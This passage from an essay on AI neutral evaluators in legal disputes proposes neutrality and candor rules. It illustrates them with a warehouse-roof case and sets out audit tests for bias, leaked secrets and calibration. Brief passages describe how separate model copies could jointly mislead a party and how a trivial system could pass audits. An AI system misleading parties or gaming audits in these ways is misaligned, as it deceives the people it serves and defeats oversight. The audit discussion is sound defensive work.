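Kovach and Love objected mainly to combining mediation with evaluation. They accepted neutral evaluation as a separate process under its own name, which is roughly how the San Francisco court treats it.

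What remains of the objection is much stronger against pushing the parties to settle than against forecasting what a judge would do. Leonard Riskin, another law professor, helps to separate the two. In the 1990s he sorted mediators by whether they evaluate the case or only help the parties talk, and by how broadly they define the problem. In 2003 he replaced the first distinction with a scale from "elicitive" to "directive", which measures how hard the mediator steers. A mediator can give an opinion without steering anyone, and can push hard for a settlement without predicting a judge's decision.

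Combining the jobs still causes trouble because an evaluator who has announced a 55% forecast may defend that number during the settlement talks. San Mateo County Superior Court's *Neutral Evaluation Process Guidelines* (2019) allow an evaluator to help with settlement only after finishing the evaluation, and only if the parties ask. An AI provider can easily go further by using one copy of the model for the forecast and another for the settlement talks.

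### Nine rules that someone could test

An evaluator's opinion will usually disappoint one side more than the other, so neutrality has to be about how the evaluator reaches and delivers that opinion. The first four rules below cover neutrality, and the other five cover calibrated candor, which means telling a party its chances and weak points exactly as strongly as the evidence supports. Each rule includes a description of what would break it, because otherwise a provider could always claim to have followed it.

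| Name | Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast | The forecast does not depend on which side asks. | Switching the user's side moves the forecast by more than it varies between identical runs. |
| Same report | Both sides get the forecast and the reasons in the same words, at the same time. | One side's copy has a sentence that the other's lacks, or arrives a day earlier. |
| No contradiction | A private note can add detail but can't contradict the common report. | The note gives a different forecast without naming the private fact behind it. |
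| Secrets | The evaluator doesn't disclose or hint at what a party said in confidence. | The other side gets a message that would have read differently if the evaluator had never heard the secret. |
| Weakest points | The common report names the weakest point in each side's case and how much it matters. | The report leaves one out, or is too vague for the party to answer. |
| Range | Every forecast has a best estimate and a range. | Either one appears alone. |
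| Missing evidence | The common report lists the gaps that the evaluator has found in the shared file and how far they could move the forecast. | The evaluator found a gap and left it out. |
| Limits | The common report states what the forecast rests on, how accurate the system has been, what it can't assess, and who runs it. | A party could mistake the forecast for a lawyer's opinion or a ruling. |
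| No pressure | The evaluator doesn't press a party to accept or refuse an offer. | The evaluator calls an offer good or bad, or keeps repeating the forecast to a party who hasn't asked. |

The rule about secrets forbids hints as well as disclosures. A mediator who says "I'd look again at your opponent's witness list" has given the secret away without repeating it. The test is whether the message would have been the same without the secret. This test also works well for software, because a developer can run the system with and without the secret and compare the messages.

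Naming a weak point on each side could make a lopsided case look balanced. Even a claimant with a 95% chance of winning has a weakest point, but it may hardly matter. The rule therefore requires the evaluator to state how much each point affects the forecast.

The ban on repetition matters more for AI than for human mediators, who eventually get tired and stop. A chatbot can keep explaining the risk of losing indefinitely, and a claimant may give in just to end the conversation.

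### The common report

Suppose the $100,000 dispute is about a leaking warehouse roof. The claimant, who owns the warehouse, says the respondent installed the roof badly. The respondent has an inspection report that blames blocked drains. Both sides agree that repairs would cost $100,000, and each would spend another $15,000 to reach a decision. The evaluator could send both sides this report, in which each sentence follows the rule next to it.

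| Sentence in the common report | Rule |
|---|---|
| This evaluation rests only on the documents that both sides had seen by June 1, and nothing that either side says in private will change it. | Secrets |
| Both sides are receiving it now, in the same words. | Same report |
| The part of the system that made the forecast did not know which side had asked for it. | Same forecast |
| The claimant has about a 55% chance of winning and the respondent about 45%, though anything from 45% to 65% for the claimant would be reasonable. | Range |
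| If she wins, the award will probably be about $100,000, and almost certainly between $95,000 and $105,000, because both sides accept the repair cost. | Range |
| The weakest point in her case is the inspection report, which lowers her chance from about 75% to 55%. | Weakest points |
| The weakest point in the respondent's case is that its own employee wrote the inspection report, and her chance would be about 40% if an independent engineer had written it. | Weakest points |
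| Neither side has supplied any records of drain cleaning. | Missing evidence |
| Records of regular cleaning would raise her chance to about 70%, and if no records have arrived by June 15, the forecast will fall to 45%. | Missing evidence |
| An AI system wrote this evaluation, no lawyer has checked it, and the company that runs it has no other business with either side. | Limits |
| In 150 earlier building disputes, the system gave the claimant a 50% to 60% chance, and the claimant won 81 of them (54%). | Limits |
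| The system can't tell how convincing the witnesses will be in court. | Limits |
| Neither side has to settle, and the trial judge will not see this evaluation. | No pressure |

The evaluator has already factored the missing records into the 55% forecast. It thinks there is a 40% chance that good records exist, and its forecast would be 70% with them and 45% without them, so the overall forecast is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%. The forecast drops on June 15 because a claimant who had good records would almost certainly have sent them by then.

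Naming a side's weakest points helps its opponent. But the evaluator can't explain the 55% figure without mentioning the inspection report and who wrote it, and both sides have already seen the report.

### The two private notes

Both notes follow the same template, so that neither side gets more help than the other. The claimant's note could read:

| Sentence in the claimant's note | Rule |
|---|---|
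| Your chance of winning is about 55%, as the common report states. | No contradiction |
| The respondent's lawyer will probably ask you who cleaned the drains and when. | Weakest points |
| A cleaning company's invoices would count as records, so look for them before June 15. | Missing evidence |
| Going on is worth about $40,000 to you on average after costs, but you would actually end up either about $85,000 ahead or $15,000 behind. | Range |
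| Whether to settle, and for how much, is your decision. | No pressure |

The respondent's note could read:

| Sentence in the respondent's note | Rule |
|---|---|
| The claimant's chance of winning is about 55%, as the common report states. | No contradiction |
| Her lawyer will probably argue that your employee had a reason to blame the drains. | Weakest points |
| An independent engineer could still examine the roof, though the findings might go against you. | Missing evidence |
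| Going on will cost you about $70,000 on average, but the actual cost would be either about $115,000 or $15,000. | Range |
| Whether to settle, and for how much, is your decision. | No pressure |

The evaluator may be tempted to add a sentence to the claimant's note:

> With odds this close, you would be wise to take anything above $50,000.

This breaks the rule against pressure, although it may be sensible advice. The evaluator doesn't know how badly losing would hurt her, or how much she wants a judge to say that she was right. Any settlement between $40,000 and $70,000 suits both sides if they believe the forecast, so the evaluator's choice of $50,000 also affects the bargaining. Telling her to hold out for $50,000 helps her at the respondent's expense, while telling her to take $41,000 does the reverse.

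The evaluator could instead tell her that an offer of $50,000 is $10,000 more than continuing the case is worth to her on average. This leaves her free to disagree, even though most people would draw the same conclusion. It's also consistent with the American Bar Association's opinion, which lets a mediator give truthful information even if it makes the answer obvious.

Another tempting sentence belongs in the respondent's note:

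> The claimant may be more flexible than she seems.

Mediators use sentences like this to keep people talking. If the claimant has admitted in private that she needs money by August, the sentence breaks the rule about secrets. The evaluator should avoid it even if the claimant has admitted nothing, because the respondent will assume she has and lower its offer.

### A secret that makes the common report misleading

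The rules can still conflict. Suppose that on June 5, the claimant tells the evaluator in private that nobody had cleaned the drains for three years. Her chance of winning is now about 30%, but the common report still lists it as 55%. A respondent who believes the 55% figure will pay up to $70,000 to settle, even though continuing the case would cost it only $45,000 on average. The rule about secrets protects what the claimant disclosed, but candor would require telling the respondent about it.

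The evaluator could ask her for permission to tell the respondent. She will usually refuse, because she could lose up to $25,000 in bargaining room. The evaluator can fairly remind her that the respondent's lawyer may later question her under oath about the drains, which may change her mind.

Withdrawing the common report just after a private session would reveal the secret, much as changing the forecast would. A provider could avoid this by having every forecast expire on a fixed date, but some forecasts would then expire while they were still useful.

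The evaluator could also refuse to discuss the facts of a case in private, and limit private sessions to money and timing. No secret could then affect the forecast. But the claimant would never hear that her chance of winning is only 30%, and she might turn down a good offer and lose.

The common report already contains the best available answer. The evaluator announced on June 1, before any private session, that the forecast would fall to 45% if no records arrived by June 15. Lowering the forecast then reveals nothing, because it would have fallen even if the claimant had kept quiet. The most the respondent will pay falls from $70,000 to $60,000, which is still $15,000 too much because the evaluator is keeping her secret.

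The evaluator can tell the claimant in a private note that her chance of winning is about 30% once a judge hears about the drains, so she should accept as little as $15,000. The note follows the rule against contradiction because it gives the drains as the reason for the lower figure.

The evaluator can keep her secret without helping her deceive anyone. Suppose her lawyer asks it to tell the respondent that she always looked after the drains. Under the American Bar Association's opinion, a human mediator can pass this on as her claim, but can't vouch for it while knowing that it's false. If a separate copy of the model talks to the respondent, it may not have the information that shows the claim is false, and could vouch for it by mistake. Copies that carry messages should therefore always say who made a claim and never add their own view of whether it's true.

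Using separate copies could let the system as a whole mislead the respondent without any one copy lying, so the arrangement is honest only if both sides agreed to it in advance and the evaluator describes its forecast accurately every time. If the respondent asks on June 10 whether 55% is still right, the copy answering should say that 55% is the forecast based on the documents both sides have seen, and that it has no access to anything the claimant may have said in private. The evaluator should answer this way in every case, including those where the other side has no secrets.

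## How to audit accuracy and neutrality

A provider can adopt all nine rules and still break some without noticing, so someone has to test the system. Some of this testing is easier with software than with people. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes older audits of discrimination, in which matched testers approached the same landlord and researchers looked for a pattern across many visits. Christian and Mazor point out that nobody can show that a single human decision was biased. With a language model, an auditor can run the same case again without the fact that might have biased its answer and compare the two answers.

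### Five tests

*Droit et intelligence artificielle* (Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues, 2025), a French study of tools that forecast court decisions, found no technical standard specific to AI in law, so the pass marks below are only suggestions.

| Test | What the auditor runs | What the auditor measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-swap | 200 disputes, ten times with the claimant as the user and ten times with the respondent | Gap between the two average forecasts of the claimant's chance | Average gap under 2 points, and gaps above 5 points in no more than 5% of disputes |
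| Order | The same disputes, ten times with each side's argument first | Gap between the two average forecasts | Same as for party-swap |
| Advocacy | 100 disputes, with one side's brief rewritten better and then worse | Movement toward the better brief | Under 5 points on average |
| Message-pair | 300 disputes, with and without a planted secret | Contradictions, figures that only one side received, and leaks | No contradictions or unexplained figures, and no detectable leaks |
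| Calibration | Forecasts in decided cases | Gap between the forecast and the share of wins, overall and by group | Gap within the 95% margin, with a margin of 5 points or less |

In the party-swap test, the auditor changes the user's account and phrases such as "my client", and leaves both sides' documents alone. The auditor repeats the runs because a model can give different forecasts for identical files. If single runs vary by 5 points (one standard deviation), chance alone will produce a gap above 5 points in about 2.5% of disputes with the repeated runs, so a neutral system should pass. The limit on individual disputes catches a system that favors its user in some disputes and the opponent in others, so that the average gap is zero. Another set of runs, with neither side as the user, shows which of the two forecasts moved.

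In the order test, the auditor should look at the size of each shift as well as its direction, and compare that size with the variation between runs in the same order. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed 58% of its decisions when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, but it chose the party listed first in 51% of trials, so direction alone would make it look balanced.

For the advocacy test, a lawyer has to confirm that the rewritten brief adds no facts or legal points. The forecast may reasonably move a little, since a clearer brief can make a good argument easier to follow. The 5-point limit is provisional until someone tests human judges in the same way. The auditor should also run a version that adds a strong legal point the original missed, which ought to move the forecast.

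The auditor uses the message-pair test to find three faults: contradictions, selective figures and leaks. To find contradictions, the auditor compares what each side received in the same dispute. To find selective figures, the auditor lists every number that either side received and asks for a reason if the other side didn't get it. The second-phase sheets in Mexico City would have failed this check, although every figure on them was true. To find leaks, the auditor plants a secret on one side, runs the dispute with and without it, and asks a reader which of the two messages to the other side followed the secret. If nothing leaks, the reader can only guess, and will rarely be right more than 56% of the time across 300 pairs.

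### How many decided cases a calibration test needs

If an evaluator puts 100 claims at 60%, the claimants probably won't win exactly 60 of them, even if the forecast is right. The 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the forecast as a decimal and n is the number of cases. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.24/100), or about 10 points, so anything from about 50 to 70 wins is consistent with the forecast. An evaluator whose 60% claims really succeed only 52% of the time would fall within that margin more often than not. Halving the margin takes about four times as many cases, so a 5-point margin needs about 370.

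Hyde and colleagues report that, according to the scientific literature, there should ideally be about a hundred examples for each value of any factor that could affect performance, but they acknowledge that this is often hard to achieve in law. Even with a hundred examples, calibration estimates still have the 10-point margin of error.

Accuracy figures matter most when broken down by group. Suppose the evaluator gives each of 400 claimants a 60% chance of winning and 240 of them win, which is exactly right overall. Of the 300 claimants who had lawyers, 195 won (65%), but only 45 of the 100 without lawyers did. The evaluator overstated the chances of claimants without lawyers, the people least able to question its forecast, by 15 points.

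The auditor should also check small claims separately, and compare cases where the claimant asked for the evaluation with cases where the respondent did. The auditor should list the groups in advance. With ten separate groups, even a perfectly calibrated evaluator has about a 40% chance of falling outside the 95% margin in at least one, so the auditor should confirm any failure on new cases. If a group is too small for a 5-point margin, the auditor should report it as untested.

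A small group of cases can also make a system look safer than it is. Saka notes that 25 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of 7%, but at 95% confidence the upper limit is about 11%, because a system with that error rate would get all 25 right about one time in twenty. Ruling out an error rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 cases without an error.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

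Accuracy is hard to audit mainly because a successful evaluation ends in a settlement, so nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier human decisions determine which cases have a known result. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with the same problem in medicine, among neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone finds out if they would have recovered.

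Suppose 1,000 warehouse owners sue over leaking roofs, and the evaluator gives each a 60% chance of winning. Half the owners have drain-cleaning records that the evaluator hasn't seen.

| Claimants | Number | True chance of winning | Cases that reach judgment | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With records | 500 | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Without records | 500 | 40% | 150 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 200 | 100 |

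The forecast is right on average, because 600 of the 1,000 claimants would have won if every case had gone to judgment. But respondents usually settle with owners who can produce records, so most of the cases that reach judgment are weak. The auditor sees claimants winning 50% of the time and concludes that the evaluator is 10 points too generous. With 200 cases the margin of error is about 7 points, so this false result would be statistically significant.

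The simplest partial remedy is to seal the forecasts. The provider dates and locks each forecast when the model produces it, and the auditor opens it if the case reaches judgment. This prevents later changes and rules out the model having had access to the result. Sealing does not correct the bias in the table. If the parties saw the forecast before it was sealed, their reactions add another bias, because a party with good private reasons to think the forecast is wrong is more likely to reject it and go to court.

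The auditor can sometimes correct for which cases settled. If the court file shows who had drain records, the auditor counts each decided case with records ten times (500/50) and each one without them 3⅓ times (500/150). That gives 400 + 200 = 600 wins out of 1,000, the right answer. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops a more elaborate version, which combines such weights with predicted outcomes and works only if the recorded facts explain which cases have results. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that no adjustment is possible for unrecorded facts that influenced the decisions. Parties often settle because of such facts, like a witness who has changed his story.

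An auditor who can't correct for them may only be able to narrow the answer to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out what the data can still establish in such situations. In the roofing example, the simplest calculation assumes first that all 800 claimants who settled would have lost, and then that they all would have won. This puts the true share of wins between 10% and 90%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

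It also helps if the court shares forecasts with the parties in a random half of cases and makes but seals them in the other half. Sealed forecasts can't influence who settles, so comparing the halves shows how much sharing forecasts distorts the accuracy test. But parties in the sealed half still settle for their own reasons. In Mexico City, judges had decided only about a third of the cases that had no forecast after 42 months. Withholding forecasts also deprives half the parties of information that might help them.

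Courts that assign cases to conciliators at random can also use differences between conciliators to test predictions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes earlier work that does this with human decision-makers. If one conciliator settles 90% of cases and another settles 50%, the second one's decided cases are a broader sample and a better test. They still leave out the cases that almost any conciliator would settle.

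A blind panel is the only one of these remedies that covers settled cases directly. Three experienced lawyers or retired judges read a settled file without seeing the forecast or the settlement amount, and each privately estimates the claimant's chance of winning. The average of their estimates is used in place of the missing result. But the panel can share the evaluator's mistakes, especially if both rely on the same incomplete file. It may also forecast less accurately than the system it is checking, as the two employment specialists did in the tribunal study by Watson and colleagues.

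The auditor can measure the panel's own errors by mixing in decided cases whose results the members don't know. If the panel's estimates favor claimants by 5 points in those cases, they probably do in the settled cases too. The auditor should report the results for decided and settled cases separately, because an expert's estimate is weaker evidence than a judgment. A panel is probably more useful for finding a consistent bias toward one side than for deciding whether a particular forecast should have been 55% or 60%.

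### How a bad system can pass

A system that gives every claimant a 50% chance passes the party-swap, order and advocacy tests. If claimants win half the cases overall, it also passes the calibration test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the same problem in software that screens résumés and calls it the "Illusion of Neutrality". A tool that can't tell good candidates from bad ones may treat every demographic group alike, and an auditor may mistake this for fairness.

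To catch a system that forecasts the usual win rate for every case, the auditor can add a decisive document to some of the files, such as a signed release that bars the claim. The claimant's forecast chance of winning should then fall sharply in those files. The auditor should also check that the system's Brier score is lower than the score from forecasting the usual win rate every time.

Another check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer is whether an AI judge consistently prefers one side of a case, whoever argues it. In one version of Suttle and Lillis's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one side in 13 of the 15 cases, while GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did so in only 8. This supports their suspicion that good advocacy had less effect on the smaller model partly because it was deciding at random.

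The opposite mistake is to trust an evaluator because it is well calibrated. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 200 claimants a 60% chance of winning. Half of them have a true chance of 70% and poor briefs, and the other half have a true chance of 50% and good briefs. Claimants win 70 + 50 = 120 cases, exactly 60%, so the evaluator passes the calibration test. But its estimate is 10 percentage points too low for every claimant with a poor brief and 10 points too high for every claimant with a good one.

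If good briefs sway the evaluator, sorting the results by brief quality would reveal it, unless good briefs sway judges to the same degree. In that case the forecasts are accurate for both well-briefed and poorly briefed cases, and only the advocacy test shows that the better advocate gains an advantage.

A provider therefore shouldn't combine the five tests into one score. A perfect result on the party-swap test can't make up for leaked secrets, and it means very little if the system ignores a signed release.

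### Who audits and what they can see

Nobody appears to have published an audit of an AI dispute evaluator that covers both accuracy and neutrality. The studies of persuadability and sycophancy tested general-purpose models, not the products that parties use. The AAA reports that in early testing of its AI Arbitrator, disputes ended 20% to 25% faster and costs fell by at least 35%, but it gives no results for accuracy or neutrality.

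In spring 2017, the appeal courts in Rennes and Douai tried out forecasting software. Judges and lawyers agreed that it didn't meet their needs, according to France's Assemblée nationale. The courts were testing how useful the software was to its users, so the result shows little about whether the forecasts were right.

Hyde and colleagues made the closest attempt at an independent audit. They worked with France's national metrology laboratory, which tests industrial products, and with two legal publishers, LexisNexis and Lexbase. Each publisher had a tool that analyzed past judgments to show how similar cases had ended. The laboratory planned to list the risks in each tool's AI components and then test those components against reference data.

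In the first stage, the publishers rated each risk by severity and likelihood, and they wanted to keep using the method. But the testing never happened, because the publishers stopped supplying what the laboratory needed after a first round of meetings in June 2023. The laboratory could only write "exploratory" test plans based on its own assumptions. It concluded that certification seemed achievable, but it couldn't tell whether either tool would qualify. Both publishers have since moved on to newer products.

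These partners had volunteered for the research, so a provider with something to hide is unlikely to be more helpful. A court should therefore approve an evaluator only if its provider gives auditors access. The provider can pay for the audit, but the court or a regulator should choose the auditor.

France already certifies online mediation and arbitration services through a scheme called Certilis. According to Hyde and colleagues, the certificate covers confidentiality, impartiality and competence, among other things, and a certified service can't rely on an algorithm alone. But certification is voluntary, and they worry that it may become more of a selling point than a guarantee. None of the requirements they list sets a standard for forecast accuracy. Under the Ministère de la Justice's *Décret 2019-1089 du 25 octobre 2019* (2019), accredited bodies can suspend or withdraw a certificate,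 a feature worth copying.

An audit also depends on what the provider has kept. For each dispute, it should store:

- the model version, its instructions and the file exactly as the model received it
- every forecast it made, including any it didn't use, with the date
- every message to each side
- whether each party had a lawyer, and which side asked for the evaluation
- how the case ended, and the amount if the parties agree to share it

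Confidentiality limits what an auditor can do with these records. Parties tell the evaluator things in private that they wouldn't show an outsider, and many settlements are secret. The auditor can run every test except calibration on invented disputes. Calibration requires the forecasts, the results and the groups, but usually not the documents. The auditor's software could run on the provider's computers and release only totals, leaving out any group so small that a reader could identify the parties.

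Keeping auditors out of the case files protects the parties but makes failures harder to explain, because the auditor can't see what the evaluator missed. Invented disputes may also be tidier than real ones, so a system that keeps secrets in the test could still leak them in practice. The provider could ask parties to let an auditor read their messages, but people who had a bad experience might be more or less willing than others to agree, which could bias the sample.

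### When the model changes

An audit covers only the version the auditor tested. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis tested argument order, so they had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro and rerun the original prompts on it to make a valid comparison. Among the risks of legal forecasting tools, Hyde and colleagues list that performance can drop unnoticed after an update.

A provider should repeat the party-swap, order, advocacy and message-pair tests before it releases a new model, changes the instructions or adds a new source of past cases. Repeating them takes mostly computing time. If only the layout of the report changes, the provider need only check the messages. A major change in the law can make the forecasts wrong even if the software stays the same, so the provider should run a new calibration test after one.

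Checking calibration takes much longer. Suppose a service handles 2,000 disputes a year, estimates about a 60% chance of winning in a fifth of them, and 10% of those reach judgment. That is 40 decided cases a year, so collecting 370 would take more than nine years, and the provider will have replaced the model many times by then. Testing the new model on old decided cases is risky, because its training data may include the results.

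The provider can instead run the old and new versions side by side on the same pending cases. If their forecasts rarely differ by more than 2 points, the old version's record is still reasonable evidence about the new version. If they differ more, the provider has to start a new record and disclose how short it is. The common report's sentence on the 150 earlier building disputes should therefore name the version that made the forecasts for them.
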